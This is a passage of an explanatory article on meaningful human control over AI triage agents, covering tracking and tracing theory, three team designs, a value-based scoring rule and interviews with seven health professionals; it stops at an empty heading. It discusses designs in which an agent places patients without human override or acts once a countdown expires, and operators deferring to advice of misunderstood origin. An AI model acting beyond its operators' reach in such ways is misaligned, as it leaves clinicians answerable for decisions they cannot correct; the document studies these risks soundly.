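# Meaningful human control in AI-assisted triage: how team design changes the control people keep

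## What meaningful human control means when AI helps with triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency and prospects to decide who gets which care and in what order. In an ordinary emergency department, a nurse near the entrance usually asks about the complaint, checks pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and places the patient on a scale of urgency. A misjudgement can leave a patient waiting dangerously long, but the department still means to treat everyone. When an epidemic or a disaster brings in more patients than a hospital has beds, ventilators or staff for, the ranking determines who goes without. Clinical skill alone cannot produce that ranking, because somebody has to weigh one patient's claim against another's.

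AI decision support uses the same complaint and measurements, often with the patient's record added, and returns a suggested urgency level, an estimate of risk or a recommended placement. Some designs let the software place patients itself. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes a simulation of triage during a virus outbreak. A doctor and an artificial agent send each arriving patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home for treatment, with too few resources to follow every medical guideline all the time. Here, the agent is the AI partner in the team, whether it only advises or also decides. The operator is the person who works with it and is accountable for what the team does.

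Meaningful human control is the condition in which an AI system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of people who understand the system and bear responsibility for it. This standard is more demanding than counting the decisions an operator handles, which is a poor measure of control because a person can handle every decision without influencing any of them.

### From weapons to hospitals

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. According to Wood (2026) in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined it in 2013, when the group was pressing the UK government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The campaigners worried that nobody would be accountable if such a weapon committed a war crime, and they objected to a machine ever making the decision to take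 a life.

Governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required. In a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a collective definition. Diplomats have since moved away from the phrase, and by 2025 the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons was writing of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to find the older phrase too political. Researchers kept using the older phrase and applied it to self-driving cars and medicine.

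In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that human control and accountability should be protected wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, and they included healthcare among their examples. The concept doesn't fit triage perfectly, though. A military commander in doubt can often hold fire, but a physician with one free bed and two patients who need it helps neither by leaving it empty. Safeguards that slow decisions can therefore harm patients in triage, a problem that people debating weapons seldom had to consider.

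### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also supplied the theory that the Dutch triage studies draw on. They began by asking when a person controls an action well enough to be answerable for it. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that the person needs "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia fails the first condition if they see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but cannot leave the house. A brainwashed person fails the second, because their behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both conditions to human-machine systems by letting "the process" include machines.

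The first condition is *tracking*. A system tracks when its behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. "Responds" here means that if one of those reasons or facts had been different, the behaviour would have been different too, just as a thermometer would read lower if the room were colder. This sense of the word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

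The following example of a triage decision is adapted from *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), which reports the later Dutch experiment on pandemic triage. One intensive-care bed is free, and a fit woman of 74 and an unfit man of 52 both need it. The agent recommends the man, and the physician agrees, reasoning that he is more likely to survive if he gets the bed.

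We can test whether the recommendation tracked that reason by changing either the facts or the reason. If the man's kidneys had already failed and his chances had fallen below hers, an agent that tracked the reason would have recommended the woman. If the hospital had ruled that the bed should go to whichever patient arrived first, the recommendation should have followed the new rule. But suppose the agent had learned from past admissions to favour anyone under 60. It would recommend the man in every version, so although it gave the physician's answer in the actual case, it was tracking age instead of the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure in an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

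They accept that a system that works with probabilities can track reasons well enough. How reliable it must be depends on the purpose, and they set no figure. The reasons also need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow traffic law rather than its driver's private reading of it, and a triage agent might similarly track a national guideline that the physician on duty dislikes. A system can therefore be under human control without being under that physician's control, and a good deal of confusion in the field comes from treating the two as the same.

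The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may no longer be able to control the car, but is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink.

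In the single-bed example, suppose the developers know that their agent performs badly for patients over 70 because few such patients were in its training data. They do not feel responsible for its use, since a physician makes the final decision. The physician accepts that responsibility but has had no training with the agent and believes it works equally well at every age. Together they have the knowledge and sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no one person has both, so the condition fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. They propose that operators should check before a shift starts whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make that check practicable.

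A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without being good. For example, a hospital board could meet both while deliberately having its agent rank patients by wealth, if it knew exactly what the agent would do and that people would hold the board to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, which is sensible because the board is culpable through its control over the agent.

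### Four properties that designers can work with

Tracking and tracing give little guidance on what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties to help fill that gap. A group of engineers, designers and philosophers, mostly at Delft University of Technology, developed them through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated vehicles and AI-based hiring, so the properties are reasoned proposals, not experimental findings. They also apply fairly well to triage.

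The first is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify the situations in which a system morally ought or ought not to operate. A hospital might let the agent rank adults with the epidemic illness but not use it for children or for any decision to withdraw treatment already begun. The researchers concede that the boundaries of such a domain will remain unclear, so people have to judge when a case falls outside it.

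Second, the human and the agent need compatible *representations* of the task, each other's abilities and the reasons at stake. If the agent uses "fit" to describe exercise habits and the physician uses it to mean free of chronic disease, they will appear to agree on cases where they do not.

The third property is a matching of *ability, authority and responsibility*. Following earlier work on human-machine systems, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues put them in an order:

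ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over. Ability includes skill, tools, information and time. If a hospital holds a physician responsible for every placement, but the physician sees the agent's placements only after porters have moved the patients, the physician has more responsibility than ability.

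The last property is *explicit links* between what the agent does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally weighty choice about the system should know at that moment that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to start from an outcome (the woman died on the ward) and readily find the human decisions that led to it, such as the weight somebody gave to age. That requires logging and reporting, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property may require more than the original tracing condition did.

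### Approval and trust

The third property explains why a formal right to approve is not control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has final authority over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations, and so has largely lost the ability to use that authority. In triage, people often lack the time to use theirs. A physician who must approve sixty placements an hour has one minute for each, even when a patient is deteriorating in front of them. A NATO research group's definition, which van der Waa and colleagues adopt as a starting point, therefore requires that people be able to make informed choices early enough to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, also hold that control is more than a right to operate a system, and tie it to understanding, effective intervention and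 traceable responsibility.

Trust is an attitude towards the agent, while control is a relation between a person's reasons and what the team does. The two do not always go together. An operator may trust an agent completely and therefore stop checking it, or distrust an agent that leaves no way to reverse its placements. Van den Bosch and colleagues want *calibrated* trust, meaning trust in line with what the agent can do. Calibration helps an operator know when to step in, but it does not provide the means to do so. A rise in trust after a redesign is therefore not evidence that control has also risen.

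### Subjective, normative and moral control

Researchers need something they can observe to study control in a working team. Van den Bosch and colleagues divide control into three components, according to what the leader of a human-AI team is trying to achieve.

*Subjective control* is how much operators feel they direct the team's decisions. It tends to grow when they have time to follow what the agent is doing and when its suggestions make sense, and to shrink when the agent does something quite different from what they thought it was instructed to do.

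*Normative control* is the operator's power to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. This responsibility falls to a person because guidelines contain terms like "proportional" that need judgement in context, and because the law can hold a person accountable but not a machine.

*Moral control* is the operator's power to make the team act on the operator's own moral values. It matters most when the rules don't settle a case. If a guideline favours younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones, the two criteria conflict for the woman of 74 and the man of 52, and the physician has to rely on personal conviction.

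Van den Bosch and colleagues present the three as necessary and interrelated, and acknowledge that meaningful control may involve more. They look only at the team leader, although they agree that developers, hospitals and society share in controlling a system.

Measuring any of the three does not prove that control exists. The problem is clearest for rules. If a guideline puts younger patients first but the agent ranks patients by time of arrival, the team will still comply perfectly on a night when the younger patients happen to arrive earlier, even though the operator has had no influence. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise this problem and call compliance a weak measure that correlates with normative control but does not establish it.

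How much control people feel is also an unreliable guide to how much they have. People differ in how much influence they generally believe they have over machines, and this affects how much control they report in a particular case. An operator who has clicked "approve" forty times may feel in charge of decisions that would have been the same without the operator. Conversely, a physician who wrote careful instructions before the shift may feel idle and powerless while the agent follows them exactly.

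Moral control is hard to verify, even though physicians know their own values best. The usual evidence is that the team's decisions agree with the physician's values, but this agreement has several possible causes. The agent may have followed those values, or it may have reached the same decision for other reasons, as with the rule about patients under 60. The physician may also have read the recommendation first and been persuaded by it, in which case the agent influenced the physician.

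All of these gaps have one source. Tracking concerns what *would* have happened if the reasons had been different, but a record of decisions shows only what did happen. Better evidence comes from deliberately changing something, such as giving the agent a flaw or altering the instructions, and seeing whether the team's decisions follow the human or the machine. Questionnaires and compliance scores are still useful, particularly when they disagree, because a hospital that finds a strong feeling of control alongside poor compliance knows where to investigate.

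### Is the idea too vague to test?

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, observed that the principle was immensely popular among states but that they had reached no consensus on its meaning. These facts are connected, because states can all endorse a phrase that each interprets in its own way. Crootof did not dismiss the phrase as useless, since imprecision helps when many countries must agree on rules for a technology that is still changing. To limit the vagueness, Crootof proposed a floor under which no one may interpret the principle in a way that weakens the existing protections of humanitarian law. A medical version could use patients' existing rights and clinicians' existing duties as the floor.

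An engineer cannot work out what to build from a minimum standard alone, however, and here the vagueness of "meaningful human control" is a bigger problem. The phrase leaves open who should have control (the nurse, the developer, the hospital, the patient), over what (the training data, the inputs, the final placement), and for what purpose. If the purpose is to reduce errors, people should be placed wherever they reduce errors most, which may be far from the individual decision. If the purpose is to have someone who can answer to the family, a named physician who understands the case well is essential, even if this does not improve accuracy.

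Van den Bosch and colleagues reply that people could argue forever about "sufficient information" or "proper training" in the abstract, so such terms should be defined for one task, one team and one setting. The reply works, but it limits how far results apply. A test made for a simulated pandemic ward measures control on that ward, and its results do not transfer to a children's hospital just because both use the phrase "meaningful human control".

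### Whose reasons, and which?

"Reasons" can mean two things. A *motivating* reason is the consideration a person acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, a triage nurse might rank a confused man low because the nurse believes he is drunk, when his blood sugar is dangerously low. The man's supposed drunkenness is the nurse's motivating reason, but his low blood sugar is a normative reason to put him at the front of the queue. An agent that tracked the nurse's motivating reason would repeat the mistake.

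That seems to favour normative reasons. Theories of responsibility favour them too, since addicts act on motivating reasons all the time but have lost the capacity to respond to good ones. Yet this choice creates a new difficulty, because on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, good reasons belong to everyone equally. If the reason to give the man the bed is that doing so produces the most benefit, it is as much the programmer's reason as the physician's, and we cannot work out who should answer for the outcome from the fact that the agent tracked it. The most promising solution is to use tracking to specify what the system should respond to, and tracing alone to settle who is responsible.

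The distinction matters for measurement because moral control, as Van den Bosch and colleagues define it, concerns the operator's own values, whatever they are. A physician with a prejudice against smokers could have excellent moral control over an agent that gives smokers lower priority. Comparing decisions with a guideline gives some protection against this, which is a reason to assess normative and moral control together.

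Even when an agent responds to the right kind of reasons, those reasons may not settle the choice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases cause problems for both tracking and tracing. They are common in triage under scarcity. If age and fitness favor different patients and nothing fixes their relative weight, an agent that picks the man and an agent that picks the woman may each be responding to all the reasons. The physician still has to choose, and an agent that presents one option as correct hides the fact that there was a choice to make.

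### Must a person be in the loop?

Military writers distinguish three kinds of system. A person *in* the loop takes part in each decision, a person *on* the loop can override the system, and no one can guide a system *off* the loop once it is running. Wood argues that control does not have to weaken at each step, though many people assume it does. In Wood's view, control depends on whether a system is *will-extending*, meaning it carries out what a competent person has decided, or *will-offloading*, meaning the person hands the decision over to it. Suppose a commander knows that an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, and so restricts it to a place and time with no bulldozers. The commander has controlled the weapon through those limits, even though no one can call it back.

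Wood also rejects the requirement that the system itself respond to moral reasons. A thermostat cannot detect that a visitor's illness makes a cold room dangerous, but its owner still controls it, and if the cold harms the visitor, the fault lies with the owner who forgot to adjust it. Wood disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than it seems, because they also accept that people can control a system from a distance in space and time. Like them, Wood holds that deployers must understand a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do.

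Applied to triage, the argument supports having a hospital fix its priorities in advance and letting an agent apply them. Van der Waa and colleagues agree that such a team can be under meaningful control with nobody in the loop. The weak point is that the hospital must foresee the cases the agent will meet. A commander can choose an empty field at night, but an emergency department has to take whoever arrives. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that moral judgement in a complex domain may be hard to express in numbers, so that the agent has to improvise in cases its instructions didn't cover. Wood's argument assumes that users act in good faith, excludes systems that keep learning in the field, and would need adapting before it applied outside the military.

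*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position on AI agents that carry out long chains of actions. Under its approach, people set rules, values and limits beforehand, and inspect and revise them afterwards. The rules include conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to a person, so advance control and live intervention complement each other. In a triage department, the agent might have to hand over any pair of patients whose order changes when the weight on age changes slightly. The physician would then see the woman of 74 and the man of 52, but would not have to see the hundred placements that stay the same under every reasonable weighting.

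Wood argues that decision support, where the machine only recommends and a person makes every choice, is the typical case of will-offloading, even though it looks like the safest arrangement. In Wood's account, the recommendation comes first and frames the person's thinking, and people who believe that the machine judges better than they do gradually stop judging. Wood allows that design and training can prevent this, and offers the distinction as a first sketch. The claim is also a prediction about behaviour, which philosophical argument cannot confirm. It holds only if clinicians actually defer to advice they would otherwise have rejected.

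## Three ways to divide triage between a person and an AI

Researchers need an exact description of how clinicians and an agent work together before they can find out whether the clinicians defer to the agent. The phrase "decision support" doesn't specify whether the physician sees the advice before forming an opinion, who is supposed to notice a mistake, or who places the patient when the physician is busy. The TNO researchers write such descriptions as *team design patterns*, which are reusable accounts of who does which task, who watches whom and when work changes hands in a human-AI team.

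Each pattern consists of a diagram and a short table. Van der Waa and colleagues draw people as round figures and agents as rectangular ones, lifting blocks that stand for tasks. Red blocks are decisions that involve moral values or ethical guidelines, and blue blocks are all the others. A dashed arrow from the physician to the agent means that the physician watches the agent. Every person has a heart, representing moral values. An agent has a full heart if it can both recognise and make moral decisions, half a heart if it can only recognise them, and no heart if it can do neither. The table lists the arrangement's requirements, expected advantages and expected disadvantages. The expected effects are hypotheses, so an entry such as "humans experience complete control" is a prediction made before people have tried the design.

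Van der Waa and colleagues chose three patterns that give the agent increasing authority: an advice design (TDP-1), a divided design (TDP-2) and an autonomous design (TDP-3).

### The advice design

In the advice design, the agent estimates a new patient's chance of survival in intensive care, on the ward and at home, and recommends one of the three. The physician then decides where the patient goes. The agent has no heart in the diagram because it makes no decisions. It is supposed to have learned from the decisions of many other doctors, so if its advice sways the physician, it does so towards those doctors' values rather than the physician's own.

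The agent explains its advice in three ways. It gives its confidence, for example as the number of similar past cases in which its advice proved correct. It lists the facts that most influenced its advice, which could reveal that it favours married patients even though the guidelines forbid this. If the physician chooses something else, it also explains why it did not recommend that choice. This last explanation can catch a physician's oversight, but a physician who accepts bad advice does not see it.

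The design requires the agent to give accurate advice and explanations that match how it actually reached that advice. With both in place, van der Waa and colleagues expected physicians to feel fully in control and to feel supported by the doctors whose decisions had trained the agent. But they also expected that advice might sway physicians without their noticing, that explanations might go unread under time pressure, and that the workload would not fall, because the physician still makes every decision and now has more to read. Van den Bosch and colleagues add that overload could itself cause the physician to lose control, despite making every decision.

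Operators who deferred to the agent in the 2021 simulation were following a simple rule based on the judgments of ten people without medical expertise. These people had decided where to place each of the 16 patients as if beds were unlimited, and the agent recommended their most common choice that still had a free bed.

### Turning an operator's values into a score

The divided and autonomous designs need an agent that can place patients itself, and it should do so according to the operator's values. The first step is *value elicitation*, or questioning people about their moral priorities. Van den Bosch and colleagues asked about four characteristics: age, gender, profession, and whether the patient was married with children at home. For each one, participants said whether it should count when intensive care beds are scarce and, if so, in which direction. For example, they could say that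 people under 60 should be less eligible than people over 60. Three possible positions on each of the four characteristics give 81 possible profiles. Software immediately turned each participant's answers into a personal agent.

The agent calculates a score for every patient:

triage score = symptoms + (age + profession + fitness + gender + marital status) ÷ 5

Symptoms count 1 if mild, 2 if moderate and 3 if severe. Each of the five characteristics in the brackets lies between −1 and +1, and together they can shift the score by at most one point. Fitness runs from −1 (very low) to +1 (very high) for every operator. Gender and marital status each count +1 if the patient fits the operator's preference, −1 if the patient is the opposite, and 0 if the operator has no preference. Age moves in half-point steps. For example, if the operator favours older patients, the agent gives −1 to anyone up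 to 20 and +1 to anyone over 80. A score of 3 or more means intensive care, 2 to just below 3 means a ward bed, and anything lower means treatment at home.

Van den Bosch and colleagues work through an example in which the operator favours older patients, women, married people and healthcare workers. Two patients arrive, both with moderate symptoms and low fitness. One is a single 28-year-old male librarian, and the other is a married 62-year-old female nurse.

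| | Librarian | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 2 | 2 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Marital status | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of the five characteristics | −4 | +3 |
| Sum divided by 5 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Triage score | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Placement | Home | Ward bed |

The difference between the two patients' scores comes entirely from the operator's answers. If the operator had given the opposite answer on all four characteristics, the librarian would have scored 2.6 and the nurse 1.2, and they would have swapped places. In this example, the agent does track the operator's stated values.

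The same values can also outweigh severe illness. If the librarian had severe symptoms, he would score 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and go to the ward instead of intensive care. The cut-offs of 3 and 2 equal the scores for severe and moderate symptoms, so even a slightly negative total moves such a patient down a level. Moving up a level takes the maximum on all five characteristics, which hardly any patient will have. In practice, the operator's preferences can move patients below the level of care that their symptoms alone would give them, or make up for low fitness and keep them at that level, but they almost never raise anyone above it.

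The rule also handles some answers oddly. When participants said that age should play no part, the agent fell back on the age scale in the ethical guidelines, which is the same scale it used for participants who wanted to put young people first. Suppose an operator thinks none of the four characteristics should count, and a 65-year-old office worker arrives with severe symptoms and average fitness. The guideline's age scale gives −0.5, the score is 2.9, and the patient goes to the ward even if an intensive care bed is free. The fallback can be defended because guidelines bind physicians whatever they personally think. But the agent is then following the guideline on age and not the operator, which matters when researchers use its decisions to measure moral control.

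The questions also let operators state the direction of a preference but not its strength. Being single can therefore count against a patient as much as being very unfit, and an operator who would use marital status only to break a tie cannot tell the agent this.

The 2021 study used a different rule that left out fitness, let each of the four social characteristics add or subtract 0.25, and set the cut-offs at 2.5 and 1.5. These cut-offs lie between the symptom scores, so a severely ill patient kept an intensive care place unless the characteristics added up to −0.75 or −1. Moderately ill patients could also move up more easily. The librarian would still go home, with a score of 1, but the nurse, if she had children, would score 3 and go to intensive care instead of the ward. The operator's values are the same in both versions. The nurse's placement changed because of the arithmetic, which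 the researchers chose without asking any operator.

### The divided design

The divided design is meant to give the agent the routine cases and leave the moral ones to the physician. The agent therefore only needs to understand values well enough to recognise a moral decision, which van der Waa and colleagues consider easier than making one. In their example, two patients need intensive care but only one bed is left. The agent passes both patients to the physician and continues placing the others. It shows the physician which patients it intends to keep and its plan for each, and the physician can take any of them back.

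If this works, the physician has fewer decisions to make and more time for each hard one. But the physician also gives up some decisions and has to spend time checking the agent's list. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that physicians might feel in control because they can change the division, yet lack the time to do it well. Van den Bosch and colleagues raise a more basic problem: telling easy cases from hard ones in advance may be harder than it seems.

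Their own handover rules illustrate this. The 2025 agent involves the physician in two situations:

- If several patients have scores within 0.5 of each other, the agent hands them to the physician.
- If no bed of the preferred kind is free, the agent alerts the physician, who can then take over the patient.

The librarian and the nurse are 1.4 points apart, so the agent would place both without consulting a person. Yet they are medically alike and differ in score only because of age, gender, marital status and job, which is surely the kind of choice that the design should reserve for a person. The agent also wouldn't raise an alert about the severely ill version of the librarian, because a ward bed is the care it calculates he should get. Meanwhile, it would hand over to a person a severely ill patient with a score of 2.6 and a moderately ill one with a score of 2.2, although their medical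 needs differ.

The 0.5 rule measures how close two scores are, but strong moral preferences push scores apart. As a result, the more an operator's values matter to a choice, the less likely the agent is to return it to the operator. It might be better to calculate each score with and without the social characteristics, and to hand over any patient whose placement changes. Without those characteristics, the librarian and the nurse would both score 1.9 and go home. The nurse gets a ward bed only because of the operator's preferences, so her case would go to the physician. In the 2021 version, the agent handed over even fewer decisions, because it did so only when two patients had the same score and one bed remained.

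It is also unclear who proposes the division. In the 2021 study, the agent proposed it and the human could overrule it. Van den Bosch and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 paper that the human assigns some patients to the agent, but in the appendix the agent redirects patients to the human. A physician who assigns patients has to look at each of them first, which takes more time than receiving patients from the agent. But a physician who receives patients from the agent will miss any moral case that the agent fails to recognise, unless they also check the patients it kept.

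*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate patterns. In the first, a person watches the machine and takes over when they notice that the situation involves a moral decision. In the second, the machine detects this and alerts the person. Both depend on the person being ready. If the machine hands over a decision with too little time or information to make it well, the person becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design, which is known as being in a *moral crumple zone*.

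### The autonomous design

Here the physician answers the value questions before the shift, and the agent then places every patient. The physician can watch and ask for explanations, but cannot reverse a placement. After the shift, the physician can revise the answers to change how the agent behaves next time. The physician thus keeps control through a cycle of instructing, observing and correcting, but each correction comes too late for the patients whose placements showed it was needed.

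This design is meant to save time, because patients get worse while they wait and an agent can place them almost at once. Van der Waa and colleagues expected people to dislike a purely supervisory role, lose track of such rapid decisions, and have trouble seeing what difference their revised answers had made. The health professionals who tried it did object to being unable to overrule the agent. In both Dutch studies, however, operators answered the value questions only once, so they never made the revisions that are supposed to give them control.

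The agent also needs a much fuller model of the operator's values than in the divided design, because it has no one to ask when those values don't settle a case. When two patients tied for the last bed in the 2021 simulation, the autonomous agent gave it to the patient who arrived first. "First come, first served" is a moral rule that is contested in intensive care, but none of the questions put to operators covered it.

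Language models offer a richer way to put a person's values into an agent, since they can read a written case along with a description of how someone decides. Turek (2024) describes In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, which aims to build decision-makers for battlefield triage that match the attributes of trusted humans. Researchers at Kitware, one of its contractors, have developed several. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced triage scenarios labelled with attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", meaning how far a patient deserves help. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) steered models by describing an attribute in the prompt. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. An unsteered model treated the thief first because the thief's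 injuries were worse, but when told to give moral desert a high weight, it chose the other person. Across four models, steering raised agreement with the target attribute from about 50% to between 66% and 75%, so at least a quarter of decisions still didn't match it. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) found that 64 military medical staff chose an AI aligned with their own attributes over an unaligned one in 85% of forced choices. The staff clearly preferred the aligned AI, but the result doesn't show that they would have delegated to either if they could have kept the decision. Matching an individual may also be harder than matching an attribute. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which concerns the allocation of donor kidneys, found that models shown a few examples of a person's choices did not recover that person's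 preferences.

### Patterns from military and naval work

Later pattern sets from military research help to show what each triage design demands of the physician. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns, each of which depends on a particular kind of knowledge or trust:

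- *Real-time control* requires an accurate picture of what is happening now.
- *Distributed real-time control* spreads that picture over several people, who must share what they know.
- *Prior control* means giving precise instructions beforehand, so the person must be able to imagine the situations the machine will meet.
- *Goal-based control* sets an aim and leaves the actions to the machine, so the person must also understand how the machine turns aims into actions.
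- *Human-machine teaming* involves continuing cooperation and requires well-founded trust that the machine will do the right thing and coordinate when necessary.

They selected five of the 27 possible combinations because these matter most in military debates. The 27 come from three options each for what the person controls, when they control it, and who does the controlling.

The advice design is a form of real-time control, and the autonomous design is close to prior control. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of someone who plans a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred buildings. If the drone then meets an unforeseen funeral procession, the person may have lost control, even though the drone is following its instructions. In triage, the equivalent might be a pregnant patient, since none of the value questions mentions pregnancy. The divided design mixes prior and real-time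 control, and the 2023 chapter gives a reason to favour such mixtures. People who decide beforehand have more time to think but know less about the situation than people who decide on the spot.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also argue that designers should move from real-time control to the more complex patterns only for a compelling reason. The four reasons they name are that events move too fast, the machine must operate silently, communication links are poor, and there are too many machines to direct. Silent operation and poor links are rarely concerns in a hospital. The argument for an autonomous triage agent therefore rests almost entirely on speed and numbers, and it weakens whenever the queue is short enough for a physician to handle.

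All three Dutch triage designs determine who makes the decisions about a whole patient. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the steps within each decision, which are observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. It combines team design patterns with a NASA scale of eight levels of automation, and each step can have a different level. The scale runs from "Human", where a person does everything, to "Mission delegation", where a person sets a goal and has no further contact with the machine.

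Van Tuijn and colleagues developed the idea for crewless naval vessels. Two naval experts tried one interface in which the software proposed tasks and another in which it pursued goals by itself, and neither was clearly better in every situation. The researchers then built a mixed version and showed it to two more experts. Its software collects and interprets information largely by itself and ranks the possible actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres without asking, but refers safety-critical actions to the operator. The experts' preferences supported mixing levels of automation, but four people are too few to establish that it works, and the researchers say the expected benefits still need testing.

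A triage version might let the agent summarise every patient's measurements and send the clearest mild cases home, but require a physician's approval before it refuses anyone intensive care. Van Tuijn and colleagues identify *mode confusion* as one risk, in which operators misunderstand who is in control. A physician might believe that a placement is awaiting approval when the agent has already carried it out.

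The naval design also lets a safety-critical action go ahead without the operator's approval once a visible countdown runs out. This may prevent a dangerous delay at sea. But in an emergency department, a physician busy resuscitating one patient could let the countdown expire for another, and the system would carry out a placement that no person had considered.

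## Interviews with seven health professionals who tried the three designs

The TNO researchers first watched people work with the three designs to check predictions about how physicians would react to them. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues invited seven health professionals to play the doctor in the simulation, one at a time, in sessions of about two hours. Three worked in hospitals, and the other four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross. The researchers wanted to hear how each design felt to use and why. They did not try to measure differences between the designs statistically because there were so few participants.

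Every participant read the outbreak scenario and a set of guidelines based on real Dutch ones, then placed 16 patients without an agent. They then did three more rounds of 16 patients, always in the same order: the advice design, the divided design and the autonomous design. Patients got worse while they waited, so taking longer to decide could harm them. Where the guidelines gave no clear answer, participants could follow their own moral values. They thought aloud during the rounds with an agent and filled in questionnaires after each one, and the interviewer used their answers to ask follow-up questions. The eight statements about control covered topics such as time pressure, overview and responsibility for patients. None of them mentioned the agent, so most of what the study found about control over the agent comes from the interviews.

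Participants gave the task about 76 out of 100 for how well it matched triage as they knew it, and gave the sources of stress almost the same score. Two thought patients arrived too fast. Participants gave these ratings after the round without an agent, so the scores support the realism of the patients and the pressure, but not of the agents.

### Felt control in each design

In the advice design, participants found the work strenuous but felt they had enough control. They thought their decisions were consistent with both the guidelines and their own values, and all seven felt strongly responsible for the patients. Most said they could cope with the pace, partly because the agent calculated each patient's chances of survival.

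They also deferred to the agent. When its advice matched their first opinion, they took this as confirmation, and when it differed, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors in general would do. One participant reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the choices of ten people without medical expertise.

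Participants felt in control even when they changed their minds because they believed most colleagues disagreed with them. Changing one's mind for that reason can be sensible, but these colleagues did not exist. The interviews therefore show that a person can feel in charge while deferring to advice whose origin they have misunderstood, much as Wood predicted for decision support. How much influence the agent had is unclear, because Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how many decisions changed or whether the changes helped patients.

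Only six people tried the divided design, because a technical fault prevented the seventh. They liked its speed, and one deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner. This participant was dividing patients by waiting time, whereas the designers had intended the division to depend on whether a case raised a moral question.

Five participants struggled to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because every bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. Suppose one intensive care bed is left, and the agent gives it to a severely ill patient while the physician is still reading about another. The agent's decision looks routine, but it also means the physician's patient can't have the bed. When all the patients need the same beds, the physician and the agent can't treat their moral decisions as separate.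 An alert before the agent fills the last bed might help, because the physician could still compare the two patients.

Some participants felt less pressure because they had seen the agent follow the values they had given it, and they let it work on its own. Everyone valued the right to overrule how the agent divided patients and said it added to their sense of control. The average score for feeling responsible for patients fell from about 4.6 out of 5 in the advice design to 4.2. Across the six people who did both rounds, this adds up to only two or three points, which is too little to interpret.

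All seven professionals were uncomfortable with the autonomous design. They could not overrule the agent, and several found its pace overwhelming. They did not feel responsible for its decisions, and four had little motivation to supervise it. One said they did not feel part of a team because they played no role in the decisions. If a hospital adopted this design, its physicians would have to answer for placements they did not regard as their own.

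The physician is supposed to control the autonomous agent through value elicitation, but none of the participants felt that answering the value questions was a form of control, even those who thought the agent had followed their answers. One participant understood the agent's reasoning but still disagreed with some of its placements. This suggests that a few general answers given beforehand may not match what the same person would decide about a particular patient.

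Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel in control when they can quickly see the effects of their actions. They suggest that an agent could simulate the consequences of an instruction, so that a physician who gives priority to people under 60 would see at once which patients would lose their beds. The idea is promising, but the interviews don't isolate delay as the cause of the loss of control. Participants also could not overrule the agent in the autonomous design, the agent worked at a speed the researchers had chosen, and participants could not revise their answers.

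### The fixed order and the conflicting counts

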